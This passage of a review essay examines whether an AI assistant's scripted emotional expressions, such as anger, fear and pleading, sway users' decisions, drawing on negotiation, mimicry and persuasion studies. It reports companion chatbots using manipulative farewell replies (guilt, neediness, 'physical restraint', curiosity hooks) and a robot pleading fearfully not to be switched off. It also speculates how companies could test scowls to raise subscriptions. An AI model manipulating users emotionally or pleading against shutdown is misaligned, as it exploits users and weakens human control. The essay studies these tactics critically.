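Contagion can work only if people react emotionally to a machine's expression. One possible sign of such a reaction is mimicry, in which people copy an expression without meaning to. In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014) measured mimicry with electrodes over the muscles that pull up the cheeks and lower the brows. Their android, a head and shoulders resembling Albert Einstein, made happy and angry faces.

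On video, people did not mimic the android's anger, and only those who found it humanlike mimicked its smile. They did mimic an angry man on the same screen, so video itself did not prevent mimicry. When 19 other people sat face to face with the android, they frowned when it looked angry and smiled when it looked happy, typically about a second after it moved.

They did this even though the researchers had told them that Einstein was a robot. A separate group who met the android rated its capacity for mental states such as free will and emotion at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mimicry therefore doesn't seem to depend on believing that a machine feels anything. If mimicry can also change decisions, an AI assistant's scowl might affect even users who are certain that the assistant isn't angry.

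However, Hofree and colleagues measured muscle activity, not decisions. Most assistants with faces appear on screens, and people did not copy the android's anger when they saw it on a screen. Even if users did catch an assistant's anger, the contagion theory that van Kleef tested predicts that they would become less willing to concede.

People also stop simply copying an android's expressions once those expressions have consequences for them. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* (Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2018), 27 students played 32 games of dice with the Einstein android, which was sometimes their partner and sometimes their opponent. It smiled when it won and frowned when it lost, and in half the games the students could learn the result only from its face. The researchers told the students that its expressions were honest.

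The students smiled more when they won, even if they learned of their win from an opponent's frown. This suggests they weren't only mirroring the android, and what the expression meant for them clearly mattered. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed some remaining mimicry.

The students' brows also reacted differently to wins and losses when they learned the result from the android's face, but not when they read it on a screen. Hofree and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary. The android was a player reacting to its own result, while the text only announced who had won, so the comparison was not purely between a face and words.

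The dice game suggests another way the subscription scowl could fail. Users who think the assistant is on their side might take the scowl as a sign that they have made a mistake, but those who see it as a salesperson might conclude that they have avoided a bad deal.

### When the expressions belong to real people

Animated faces that show another person's expressions can change the viewer's decisions. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), 172 students in Abu Dhabi played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, each player got 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got nothing.

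Half of the students could see a simple animated face that showed their partner's expression, and the other half saw no face. A webcam tracked the partner, and software displayed the strongest emotion if it passed a set threshold. The odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high among students who saw faces. The difference came mainly after one player had defected, when students who could see each other's expressions were more likely to go back to cooperating. Oudah and Wooders think the faces made a defection look less hostile, for example because the defector seemed to regret it.

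The partner's previous choice mattered much more than faces did. After the researchers accounted for both players' choices in the previous round, the odds of cooperating were only about 1.2 times as high with faces as without them. The odds were nearly 16 times as high if the partner had cooperated in the previous round.

The two groups in this comparison may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers tested the group with faces in May and June 2023 and the group without them in November. Their main model lists 86 players although 172 took part, and it does not account for partners influencing each other, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

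This is limited evidence about scripted anger. The students knew they were seeing a real person's reactions and that their own face was visible, and being watched may have made them more cooperative. In a separate survey, more than 80 per cent of people correctly labelled the animated faces for anger and fear. But the researchers' model of individual emotions includes no separate estimate for anger, so the experiment does not show whether an angry face made anyone cooperate.

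### Fear as a warning and as a plea

A frightened face could influence a user in two ways. It could serve as a warning that the user is in danger, as in the earlier example of the transfer to a fraudster. It could also serve as a plea, suggesting that the assistant is in trouble and that the user could help, perhaps by not cancelling the subscription.

The evidence on both is very thin. None of the machine experiments described above tested whether a scripted frightened face changes a decision. Harjunen and colleagues created frightened expressions for their virtual characters but left them out because they seemed less suitable for a bargaining game. Oudah and Wooders estimated the effect of a real partner's fear, but their estimate is so imprecise that fear could have multiplied the odds of cooperating by anything from about one-eighth to nine.

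For a warning to work by inference, the user has to recognise the expression as fear rather than surprise, and believe that the assistant knows something they don't. That belief is plausible for a bank's assistant, which might have access to fraud reports. But a face cannot specify the danger, so the assistant would also have to explain it in words, and the words alone might be enough.

A frightened face might also influence a user's decision by making them uneasy. Hofree and colleagues mention research in which people frowned when they saw frightened faces, which suggests that they felt something unpleasant without copying the fear. Unease could make a user stop a payment, but it could also make them rush to complete it.

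An experimenter could test this by showing people the same written fraud warning next to a neutral, surprised or frightened face and counting how many cancel the payment. Some of the payments would have to be legitimate. If the frightened face made people cancel legitimate payments as often as fraudulent ones, it would be scaring them without helping them tell the two apart.

There is slightly more evidence on pleas, but it comes from related emotions. De Melo and colleagues describe research on human negotiation in which people conceded more to opponents who expressed disappointment or worry than to those who expressed no emotion. De Melo's team expected computer agents to have the same effect, but did not test this. Worry is also milder than the fear in a standard frightened face.

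Sadness is the closest emotion to fear that researchers have tested with a machine's face, and the results depend on what is at stake. In the second earthquake experiment of Dehghani and colleagues, people conceded an average of 0.64 packages of items they held sacred when the face was sad, compared with 0.24 when it was neutral (p = .055). When de Melo and colleagues asked people to imagine selling phones, people conceded no more to a sad face than to a neutral one.

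A plea may therefore work only when there is a victim people care about. In the earthquake story, the other family had a sick baby. An assistant about to lose a subscriber has nothing comparable to lose, unless the user believes it can suffer or has grown attached to it. Users of companion apps are the most likely to feel that way, and some of these apps already plead in writing when a user tries to leave.

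## What changes when people know the display comes from a machine

People who see an assistant as a program following a script have much less reason to respond to its frightened face than people who believe it can suffer. Most users know they are dealing with a program, but psychologists disagree about how much this knowledge weakens the effect of an expression.

### Two theories of how people respond to machines

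In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people treat computers as social actors if they show a few cues, such as using language, responding to what someone does, or doing a job that a person usually does. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) summarises the reasoning that people learned to respond automatically to rich social behaviour because, for thousands of years, only humans showed it. In experiments, people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite when giving them direct feedback, and they didn't have to believe that the computer had feelings to do so. On this theory, a user should respond to an assistant's scowl much as they would to a salesperson's.

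Jim Blascovich and his colleagues argue that the more people attribute mental qualities such as consciousness and free will to a figure, the more it influences them. A face should therefore have less influence on people who know that a program controls it. They allow for two exceptions. Automatic reactions don't depend on what people believe, which fits the finding that people frowned back at the Einstein android even though they knew it was a robot. A very realistic face might also make up for the lack of a mind.

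Politeness towards computers shows that people respond socially to machines, but not that they respond as strongly as they do to people, so it can't settle the disagreement. A better test would show everyone the same face and vary only whether they think a person or a machine controls it.

### An experiment that varied only the supposed controller

In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale tested this with two games. Every participant played against a program. Some read that their opponent was a "computer agent" designed to make decisions as people do. Others believed that another participant was controlling the face. To make that belief convincing, the researchers told them that the other player could also see an animated face representing them, and used a server to move pairs of participants through the rounds together.

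One game was the phone sale from the 2011 study, with the same scripted offers and an angry or neutral face. De Melo and colleagues wanted to clear up an ambiguity in that study, which had given the agents names such as Ethan. Some of its students may have thought that a person was behind the face. In the new version, 72 people remained after the researchers excluded those who had settled before seeing any expression. They conceded the following average numbers of points:

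| Who participants believed controlled the face | Angry face | Neutral face | Difference | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 286.7 | 101.5 | 185.2 | 0.50 |
| A computer | 166.8 | 157.3 | 9.5 | 0.03 |

The difference was statistically significant for the believed human (p = .003) but not for the believed computer (p = .837).

The other game was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma in which the program defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. One version of the face smiled after both sides cooperated and looked regretful after the program exploited the participant. A competitive version did the reverse. Neither version showed anger or fear.

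Participants who believed they faced a human cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds with the cooperative face and 55 per cent with the competitive one (r = 0.33, p = .026). Among those who believed they faced a computer, the rates were 64 and 54 per cent (r = 0.18, p = .269). De Melo and colleagues concluded that the more of a mind people attribute to a figure, the more its emotional expressions influence them.

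### Whether the two effects really differ

In both games, the expression had a significant effect when people believed they faced a human but not when they believed they faced a computer. This pattern does not show that the two effects differ. If one effect has a p-value of .04 and another has .06, only the first passes the usual threshold, but the effects may be almost the same size. Researchers have to test the difference directly.

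The 2013 paper does not report that test, but readers can calculate it from the published means and t values. Since t is a difference divided by its uncertainty, or standard error, dividing the difference by t gives the standard error. For the negotiation:

believed human: 185.2 ÷ 3.182 = 58.2

believed computer: 9.5 ÷ 0.208 = 45.7

difference between the two effects: 185.2 − 9.5 = 175.7

its standard error: √(58.2² + 45.7²) = 74.0

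175.7 ÷ 74.0 = 2.4

A difference of more than about 2 standard errors is significant by the usual standard, so the negotiation result supports the claim that belief matters. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives a difference of 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, or 0.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch published the direct test for the dilemma in a companion paper, *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, and its result agrees with the calculation (p = .486). Across the believed-human and believed-computer groups combined, people cooperated significantly more with the cooperative face (p = .020). The dilemma is therefore better evidence that expressions influence people than that the influence depends on whether people believe they are facing a human or a computer.

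The negotiation result is also less certain than it looks. The published t values match group sizes of 20 in three groups and only 12 in the group that saw an angry face and believed it was human. Concessions also varied most in that group. The ordinary formula understates uncertainty when the smallest group varies most. A formula that allows for unequal variation puts the difference between the effects at 2.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2.4, with a p-value of about .04. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 340 points.

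About a third of the 176-point difference comes from the neutral faces, because people conceded 56 fewer points to a neutral human than to a neutral computer. The result therefore doesn't only reflect how people respond to anger. Perhaps they read a calm human opponent as relaxed and willing to accept a worse deal, but expected a computer to look blank.

The experiment may also have understated the effect of belief. Participants rated how human their opponent seemed on a seven-point scale, and those told they faced a human gave an average rating of 3.84, just below the midpoint. They may have been judging the animation, but some may not have believed that their opponent was human.

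The estimate is just as uncertain when participants believed they were facing a computer. Its angry face could plausibly have reduced concessions by about 80 points or raised them by about 100, so the study doesn't show that anger from a known machine has no effect. The study also took place more than a decade ago, when few people had ever held a long conversation with a computer. De Melo and colleagues thought the results might reflect people's "current suspicion" about whether machines can have minds.

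De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch also drew a more favourable lesson from the same data. In *Agent or Avatar?*, they recommend animated faces to management researchers because people respond to them much as they do to humans, but add that the effects will be stronger if participants believe a human is in control. Both accounts fit the data because expressions from a known machine pushed behaviour in the same direction as those believed to come from a human, but less strongly.

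A later experiment counts against the idea that people ignore expressions they know come from a machine. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2014) had 186 students play six rounds of the ultimatum game with a computer agent. In each round, the student offered the agent a share of 20 lottery tickets. Some agents kept a neutral face. Others looked angry at very low offers, sad at fairly low ones and happy at fair ones that they accepted. Students offered the expressive agents 36.8 per cent of the tickets on average and the neutral ones 31.9 per cent (p = .037).

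These students knew they were playing against a program, and they rated the expressive agents as more capable of feeling. According to Blascovich, the impression of a mind gives a face influence, so a face may partly create its own influence by creating that impression. But the experiment can't show what anger contributed, because the same agents also showed sadness and joy. An expression that depends on the size of the offer also gives the student useful feedback, unlike a scowl at every refusal.

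### Other comparisons of humans and machines

Most other research in this area compares how people behave towards humans and machines in general, and doesn't test whether a particular expression has more effect when it comes from a human. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 such studies, in which the machines performed as well as the humans. They reported differences as Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d. Negative values mean that people showed less of the response towards machines:

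| Response | Hedges' g | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral behaviour and guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Aligning with the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

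If emotional expressions follow the same pattern, a plea should lose more of its effect than a warning when people know it comes from a machine. A plea depends on guilt or a wish to help, which people show less towards machines, while a warning depends on trust and a willingness to take advice. The table is less clear about anger. People who treat anger as strategic information might respond to a machine's anger almost as they would to a person's, but the 2013 negotiation suggests they don't.

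An earlier meta-analysis found that figures controlled by humans exert more social influence than those controlled by computers, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it combined opinions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions in a single measure. In more recent virtual reality research, the effect depended on what was measured. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and their colleagues combined 20 studies with 911 participants. When people thought that a person controlled a virtual figure, they felt more strongly that someone was there (g = 0.65) and judged the figure more favourably (g = 0.30), but they did not behave differently towards it.

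Conversation can also reduce the difference between how people treat machines and how they treat humans. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. In earlier experiments they review, people cooperated less with machines than with humans and felt less guilty about exploiting machines. In their own, people who could not talk to the model cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another human, but this gap was only borderline significant and faded in later games.

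*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise finds that people's cooperation depended on how the rest of their group behaved, not on whether a partner was labelled human or AI. Neither experiment tested an emotional face, but both make it risky to assume that the reluctance people felt towards computer opponents in 2013 also applies to today's AI assistants.

Knowing that a persuader is a machine doesn't seem to protect people from its arguments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared how well language models and paid humans could steer people's answers to quiz questions. More than 90 per cent of the people who dealt with a model recognised it as AI, but people still complied with the models more than with the humans.

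In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot moved people's support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Of those who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it. The label may have made little difference because many people who didn't see it realised they were talking to an AI anyway. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A basic AI label had no detectable effect on their opinion of the chatbot. Stronger warnings lowered their opinion of it but had little effect on its influence on them.

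Results from studies of persuasive text show that people don't dismiss machines in general, but those results may overstate how well a machine's scowl would work. An argument loses little when it turns out to come from a machine, because it can be good whoever makes it. A scowl's force depends on someone being displeased, which users may doubt once they know that a program controls the face.

Some recent experiments replace the human participants with language models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes models playing the prisoner's dilemma against faces that show joy or regret, in a design based on de Melo's work with people. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), models bargained with one another, and angry buyers won larger concessions but closed fewer deals. These results could matter if users start sending their own AI agents to negotiate with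 a company's assistant, but they are not evidence about how people respond.

### Why people heed human anger

A person's anger can be worth heeding for at least four reasons. The person may have reached a real limit, may be able to walk away, may have a relationship with you that you want to keep, and may face consequences for faking anger. These reasons mostly don't apply to an assistant that only offers a subscription at a fixed price.

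The phone seller from the earlier example shows why the limit has to be real. The seller began by thinking there was a 70 per cent chance that the buyer could pay $140 rather than $125. Suppose that buyers with the lower limit get angry 90 per cent of the time, and buyers with the higher limit 40 per cent of the time. An angry buyer then has the higher limit with a probability of:

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.51

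That is about the 50 per cent in the earlier example, so the seller again does better to ask for $125. But if a program shows anger to every seller, whatever the program's limit, the probability stays at 70 per cent, and a seller who knows this should ignore the anger.

An assistant selling a subscription usually can't punish the user by ending the sale, since the user wanted to keep their money anyway. In a relationship, displeasure alone can be a punishment, as when someone gives in to a friend to avoid a bad atmosphere. A user who opens a shopping assistant twice a year has no such relationship with it.

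Faking anger can also put a negotiator at a disadvantage. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) reports two experiments, one face to face and one by video. In both, negotiators demanded more from an opponent who faked anger than from one who showed no emotion, because they trusted the faker less. In the video experiment, genuine anger made the opponent seem tougher and lowered demands. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants in that experiment were selling a car and watched a video of a potential buyer, whom they were less likely to see as authentic when he was acting.

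*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faked anger brought little benefit at the time and a considerable, lasting disadvantage afterwards. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found that people openly conceded to an angry opponent of equal power but secretly sabotaged that opponent because they felt mistreated. In the subscription case, a user might likewise pay for the year and then leave a bad review.

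It is unclear whether a machine's scripted anger counts as fake in the way a person's feigned anger does. A person who fakes anger is trying to deceive, and people who notice this stop trusting them. A user who has always known that the face follows a script may not feel deceived by it. In the 2013 negotiation, anger didn't clearly backfire when people knew it came from a computer, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. Users might also distrust the company that wrote the script.

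An assistant that bargains for a company is in a stronger position. If it can offer discounts, it has a real limit on how low it can go, and its expressions could reveal something about that limit. But the company would have to tie the anger to the limit, and it would be tempted to show anger in every negotiation, which would make the anger uninformative. Customers could find this out by comparing their experiences, but if they don't, the bluff might work for a long time.

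If the assistant can refuse a refund, end a conversation or close an account, its anger can work as a threat. Users only have to learn that a penalty tends to follow the scowl, and nobody has to feel anything. A program may be better than a person at making such threats credible. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people carried out their threats to punish a partner's defection only about half the time. The language model rarely defected first, but once its partner had defected, it kept punishing for longer than humans did.

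If a company used an assistant's angry face to threaten users with a penalty, a red warning light or a written sentence would work just as well, so the threat's effect would come more from the company's power than from the face. The face might still make the threat more noticeable, or let the company imply a penalty it would rather not put in writing.

### Robots that plead not to be switched off

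A plea works differently from a threat because the reason to comply is the machine's supposed feelings. Horstmann and colleagues tested such a plea with 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes planning a weekly schedule and playing a question game with a robot. They could then choose whether to switch it off. For some, the robot objected and expressed fear of being switched off, while for others it stayed silent. The participants thought they were testing a new algorithm and did not know an experimenter was controlling the robot from another room.

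People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected. This is some of the most direct evidence that an expression of fear by a supposed machine can change what people do. But the robot expressed fear in words, so the experiment doesn't show that a frightened face would have the same effect. Participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, whereas a user who gives in to an assistant's plea not to cancel a subscription has to keep paying.

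People may have responded to the robot's objection without thinking it was afraid. Some may have taken the objection as information, for example that switching the robot off would disrupt the test. The experiment also had no human comparison, so it can't show whether people respond equally to robots and humans. It does show that a machine's plea can have some influence, which is enough to support Nass and Reeves's weaker claim.

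Horstmann and colleagues found that people hesitated longest over an objecting robot when it had previously been businesslike. The researchers had expected the longest hesitation when the robot had been sociable and told people about itself. Sympathy alone does not seem to explain this result, and they suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. If so, an otherwise neutral assistant that suddenly looked frightened might make users pause, at least the first time.

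A strong instruction can outweigh sympathy for a machine. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot, rather than a person, supposedly received the electric shocks. Participants felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. A user may likewise feel bad about an assistant's frightened face and still press "Cancel", particularly if they need the money.

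### Advantages that machines have over human persuaders

A machine can make up for having less effect on each user than a person would by trying more often. A salesperson gets tired and may be embarrassed to ask a fifth time, while an assistant can bring up a subscription every week at almost no cost to the company. But repetition may also annoy users or teach them to ignore the assistant's expressions, so more attempts don't necessarily lead to more sales.

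The company can find out which of these happens, because it can test far more people than any laboratory can. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 3 per cent of users who first decline an offer later accept it, and that a scowl would raise this to 3.3 per cent. The company would need about 53,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If ten million users decline the offer, the scowl would bring in 30,000 more subscribers. An experiment with 12 or 20 people in a group has almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a lack of significant results in the laboratory does not show that scripted anger is useless to a large company.

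Testing also makes the average effect of an angry face less important. The company could stop showing the angry face to users who resist it and keep showing it to those who give in, or use anger with some people and sadness with others. Human salespeople also adapt to their customers, but they learn from far fewer of them.

Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, review evidence that language models persuade people better when they tailor messages to a person's personality, politics or moral views. An assistant may get much of this information by talking to its user. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people disclose to machines and to humans.

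Machines can also learn to read one person's face. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, had 66 people negotiate with a humanoid robot under two conditions. In one, the robot used a general model of facial expressions. In the other, it used a model that had been trained on the participant's face and kept learning during the negotiation. The robot tended to hold firm when a person's expression became more positive and to give ground when the expression became more negative.

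With the personalised model, the robot got better deals for itself and participants conceded at a higher rate. Participants' own results did not change significantly, so it is not clear that the robot's gain left them worse off. The study tested the robot's ability to read faces, not to display emotions. A company could combine the two and show a scowl only when a user already looked uncertain.

Users who become attached to an assistant could have a relationship with it that they don't have with a shopping assistant. Horstmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took three times as long to switch off a robot if it had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. That difference appeared after a single session, and some users of companion apps talk to the same character every day for months. They may know that the character is a program and still not want to upset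 it.

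## Emotional pressure by chatbots in use, and what a face would add

Companion apps let users talk with a character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of these characters protest or plead when a user says goodbye. Because they do this in writing, researchers know much more about emotional pressure from a product's words than from its facial expressions.

### Which assistants have a face

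A few companies have given their assistants animated faces. Hamada and Gu report that xAI (now SpaceXAI) added three-dimensional animated characters to its Grok app for paying subscribers in July 2025. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes one of them, Ani, as a sexualised cartoon figure in the style of Japanese dating simulators who offers subscribers flirtatious role play. In January 2026 the hardware company Razer announced a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on the user's desk.

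Neither of these accounts mentions whether the characters can look angry or frightened. A company that sells flirtatious characters has an obvious use for a smile, and perhaps for a hurt look when the user leaves, but hurt is closer to sadness than to anger or fear.

Other recent products work through text or voice. *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (SpaceXAI, 2026) presents a list of named bots that send the user messages about their work. OpenAI's GPT-Live (July 2026) is a voice service that can take in and produce speech at the same time. The Deskmate program adds a face to a commercial voice assistant so that researchers can change only the face, which they otherwise have no way to do.

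Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps, was still running in early December 2026, after the company had filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced the filing on 12 October, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The company kept the app and paid subscriptions going but said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and said the platform would continue under the new owner.

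According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the sale covers 21 million user accounts, state regulators are objecting, and a court hearing is due in December. The company also faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

### What companion apps write when users say goodbye

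Software can time a plea to a user's departure only if the user gives some sign of leaving. To find out how often users do, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first searched conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg". They found at least one in 23.2 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in just under 12 per cent of conversations with two newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations contained one, so the most involved users are also the most likely to say they are leaving. A designer could use the same list of expressions to trigger a scowl on an assistant's face.

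The researchers then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a character. The researchers then sent one of a set of stock goodbyes and recorded the reply. Two of them independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost perfectly.

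| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Across all 1,200 replies, the figure is 31.2 per cent. No person was trying to leave these conversations, so only the apps' side was real, despite the phrase "real farewells" in the abstract.

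If people say goodbye in 12 per cent of conversations, and 37.4 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then roughly one conversation in 22 includes such a reply. The true figure depends on which apps people use and how long they talk.

The most common tactic, used in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21 per cent, the character implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 20 per cent it pressed the user with questions. Another 16 per cent offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie or a piece of news, and 13 per cent used the language of physical restraint. A few ignored the goodbye. The shares total more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

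A character that says it cannot bear to be abandoned comes closest to showing fear, and one that refuses to let the user go comes closest to showing anger, though none of the categories is strictly a display of either emotion. Some of the restraint replies described bodily actions between asterisks, such as grabbing the user by the arm, which an animated character could act out.

The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so a possessive reply could come from a character whose creator wanted a possessive partner. Because the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, De Freitas and colleagues regard them as default behaviour. But they say nobody yet knows whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, optimisation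 or training, or whether designers are aware of them.

Flourish shows that a companion app can do without manipulative replies. It gave none in 200 attempts, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 2 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

### Which replies keep people talking

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then told participants to choose and send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

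The table shows what they did next. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which other people read the same manipulative replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
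| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Needy plea ("I exist solely for you") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The curiosity hook, which expresses no strong emotion, was by far the most effective. The needy plea, the closest to a display of fear, had the smallest effect.

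According to the paper, manipulative replies increased messages "by up to 14x", but the printed averages give a ratio of nearly 16 (3.60 ÷ 0.23 = 15.7). The paper's figure probably counts only the increase, since the extra 3.37 messages are 14.7 times the neutral average. The same method reproduces its figures of six times for words and five times for minutes. Both multiples make the change sound larger than it was, because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral farewell. The hook added about three short messages and 82 seconds per person.

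The hook also had a built-in advantage over telling people that Jessie needs them, because they have to send a message to hear the "one more thing." Staying took only participants' time, whereas keeping a subscription also costs money.

Many of the extra messages were second attempts to leave. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative farewell, 50 for each type of farewell, and found that 75.4 per cent said again that they wanted to go. About 43 per cent were polite, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent objected. The average of 0.93 further messages after the needy plea may therefore mostly reflect people repeating their goodbyes.

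Participants were often polite even when the chatbot was at its clingiest. In one conversation, it wrote that it feared being left alone again, and the participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough." Another participant offered to come back after eight in the evening after the chatbot refused to let them go. This fits Nass and Reeves's finding that people are polite to computers. It also shows how a display can delay someone without changing their mind.

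### Anger and curiosity, but not guilt

Neither guilt, which a plea might be expected to provoke, nor enjoyment explained any of the effects De Freitas and colleagues found. After the chat, participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor, such as a feeling.

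People who received manipulative replies felt angrier, and angrier people wrote more messages and more words, though they did not stay significantly longer. Some told the chatbot off. One asked whether it was threatening them, and another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Measuring engagement by the number of messages does not distinguish such replies from friendly chat.

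Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. For the needy plea, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, apparently because neediness made people less interested in what the chatbot would say next. These feelings were not randomly assigned, and participants reported them only after deciding whether to stay. The evidence about why the replies worked is therefore weaker than the experiment's evidence about whether they worked.

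The lack of guilt may also be because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt for this reason, since people feel it mainly towards those they are close to. Users of companion apps can become much more attached, and some reported reactions like grief when Replika removed its erotic role play. A plea that had little effect in this experiment might work well on such users.

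In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the researchers tested whether a longer conversation strengthens the curiosity hook. The hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. Participants were more curious after the hook than after the neutral farewell, but they expected to enjoy continuing about the same amount, with averages around 57 on a 100-point scale. The follow-up did not include the needy plea, so it is still unknown whether pleas grow stronger as people get to know a chatbot. Ten extra minutes of conversation would have revealed little about that.

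### What pressure costs a company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company. Each read one reply from the app to a goodbye, then said how likely they would be to stop using the app or speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

The needy plea and physical restraint did significantly worse than the neutral reply on all four questions. The plea raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70 and the intention to speak badly of the app from 35 to 62. In the earlier experiment, it had produced less than one extra message per person. Pressure to answer increased only the intentions to quit and to speak badly of the app, and "You're leaving already?" increased only perceived liability.

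The curiosity hook did an app's maker no significant harm on any of the questions, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tested all these replies would therefore keep the hook and drop the plea. Participants were saying what they would do with an imaginary app after a single message, and real users might put up with more from a character they like. At least one participant in the Jessie experiment was annoyed enough to post a screenshot on Reddit, where others who had taken part called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

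Even the hook is somewhat less effective when people suspect manipulation. In an updated abstract under the same title, for a webinar in April 2026, De Freitas (2026) reports that people who see an intention to manipulate respond less to curiosity. The abstract gives no figures, but the result fits the finding mentioned earlier that a chatbot became less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them.

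However, people can dislike a chatbot and still be persuaded by it. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each discussed a charity with one of eight text chatbots. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The overall combination of traits did not affect donations, but people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to give more, even though they felt worse and rated it less trustworthy and less competent. The researchers had predicted that optimism would raise more money.

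A needy or pessimistic assistant could therefore score badly in a satisfaction survey and still bring in money. However, the result for pessimism was only a tendency, and a charity's pessimism is about a cause that donors may care about, whereas an assistant's plea is about itself.

### Talking figures compared with text

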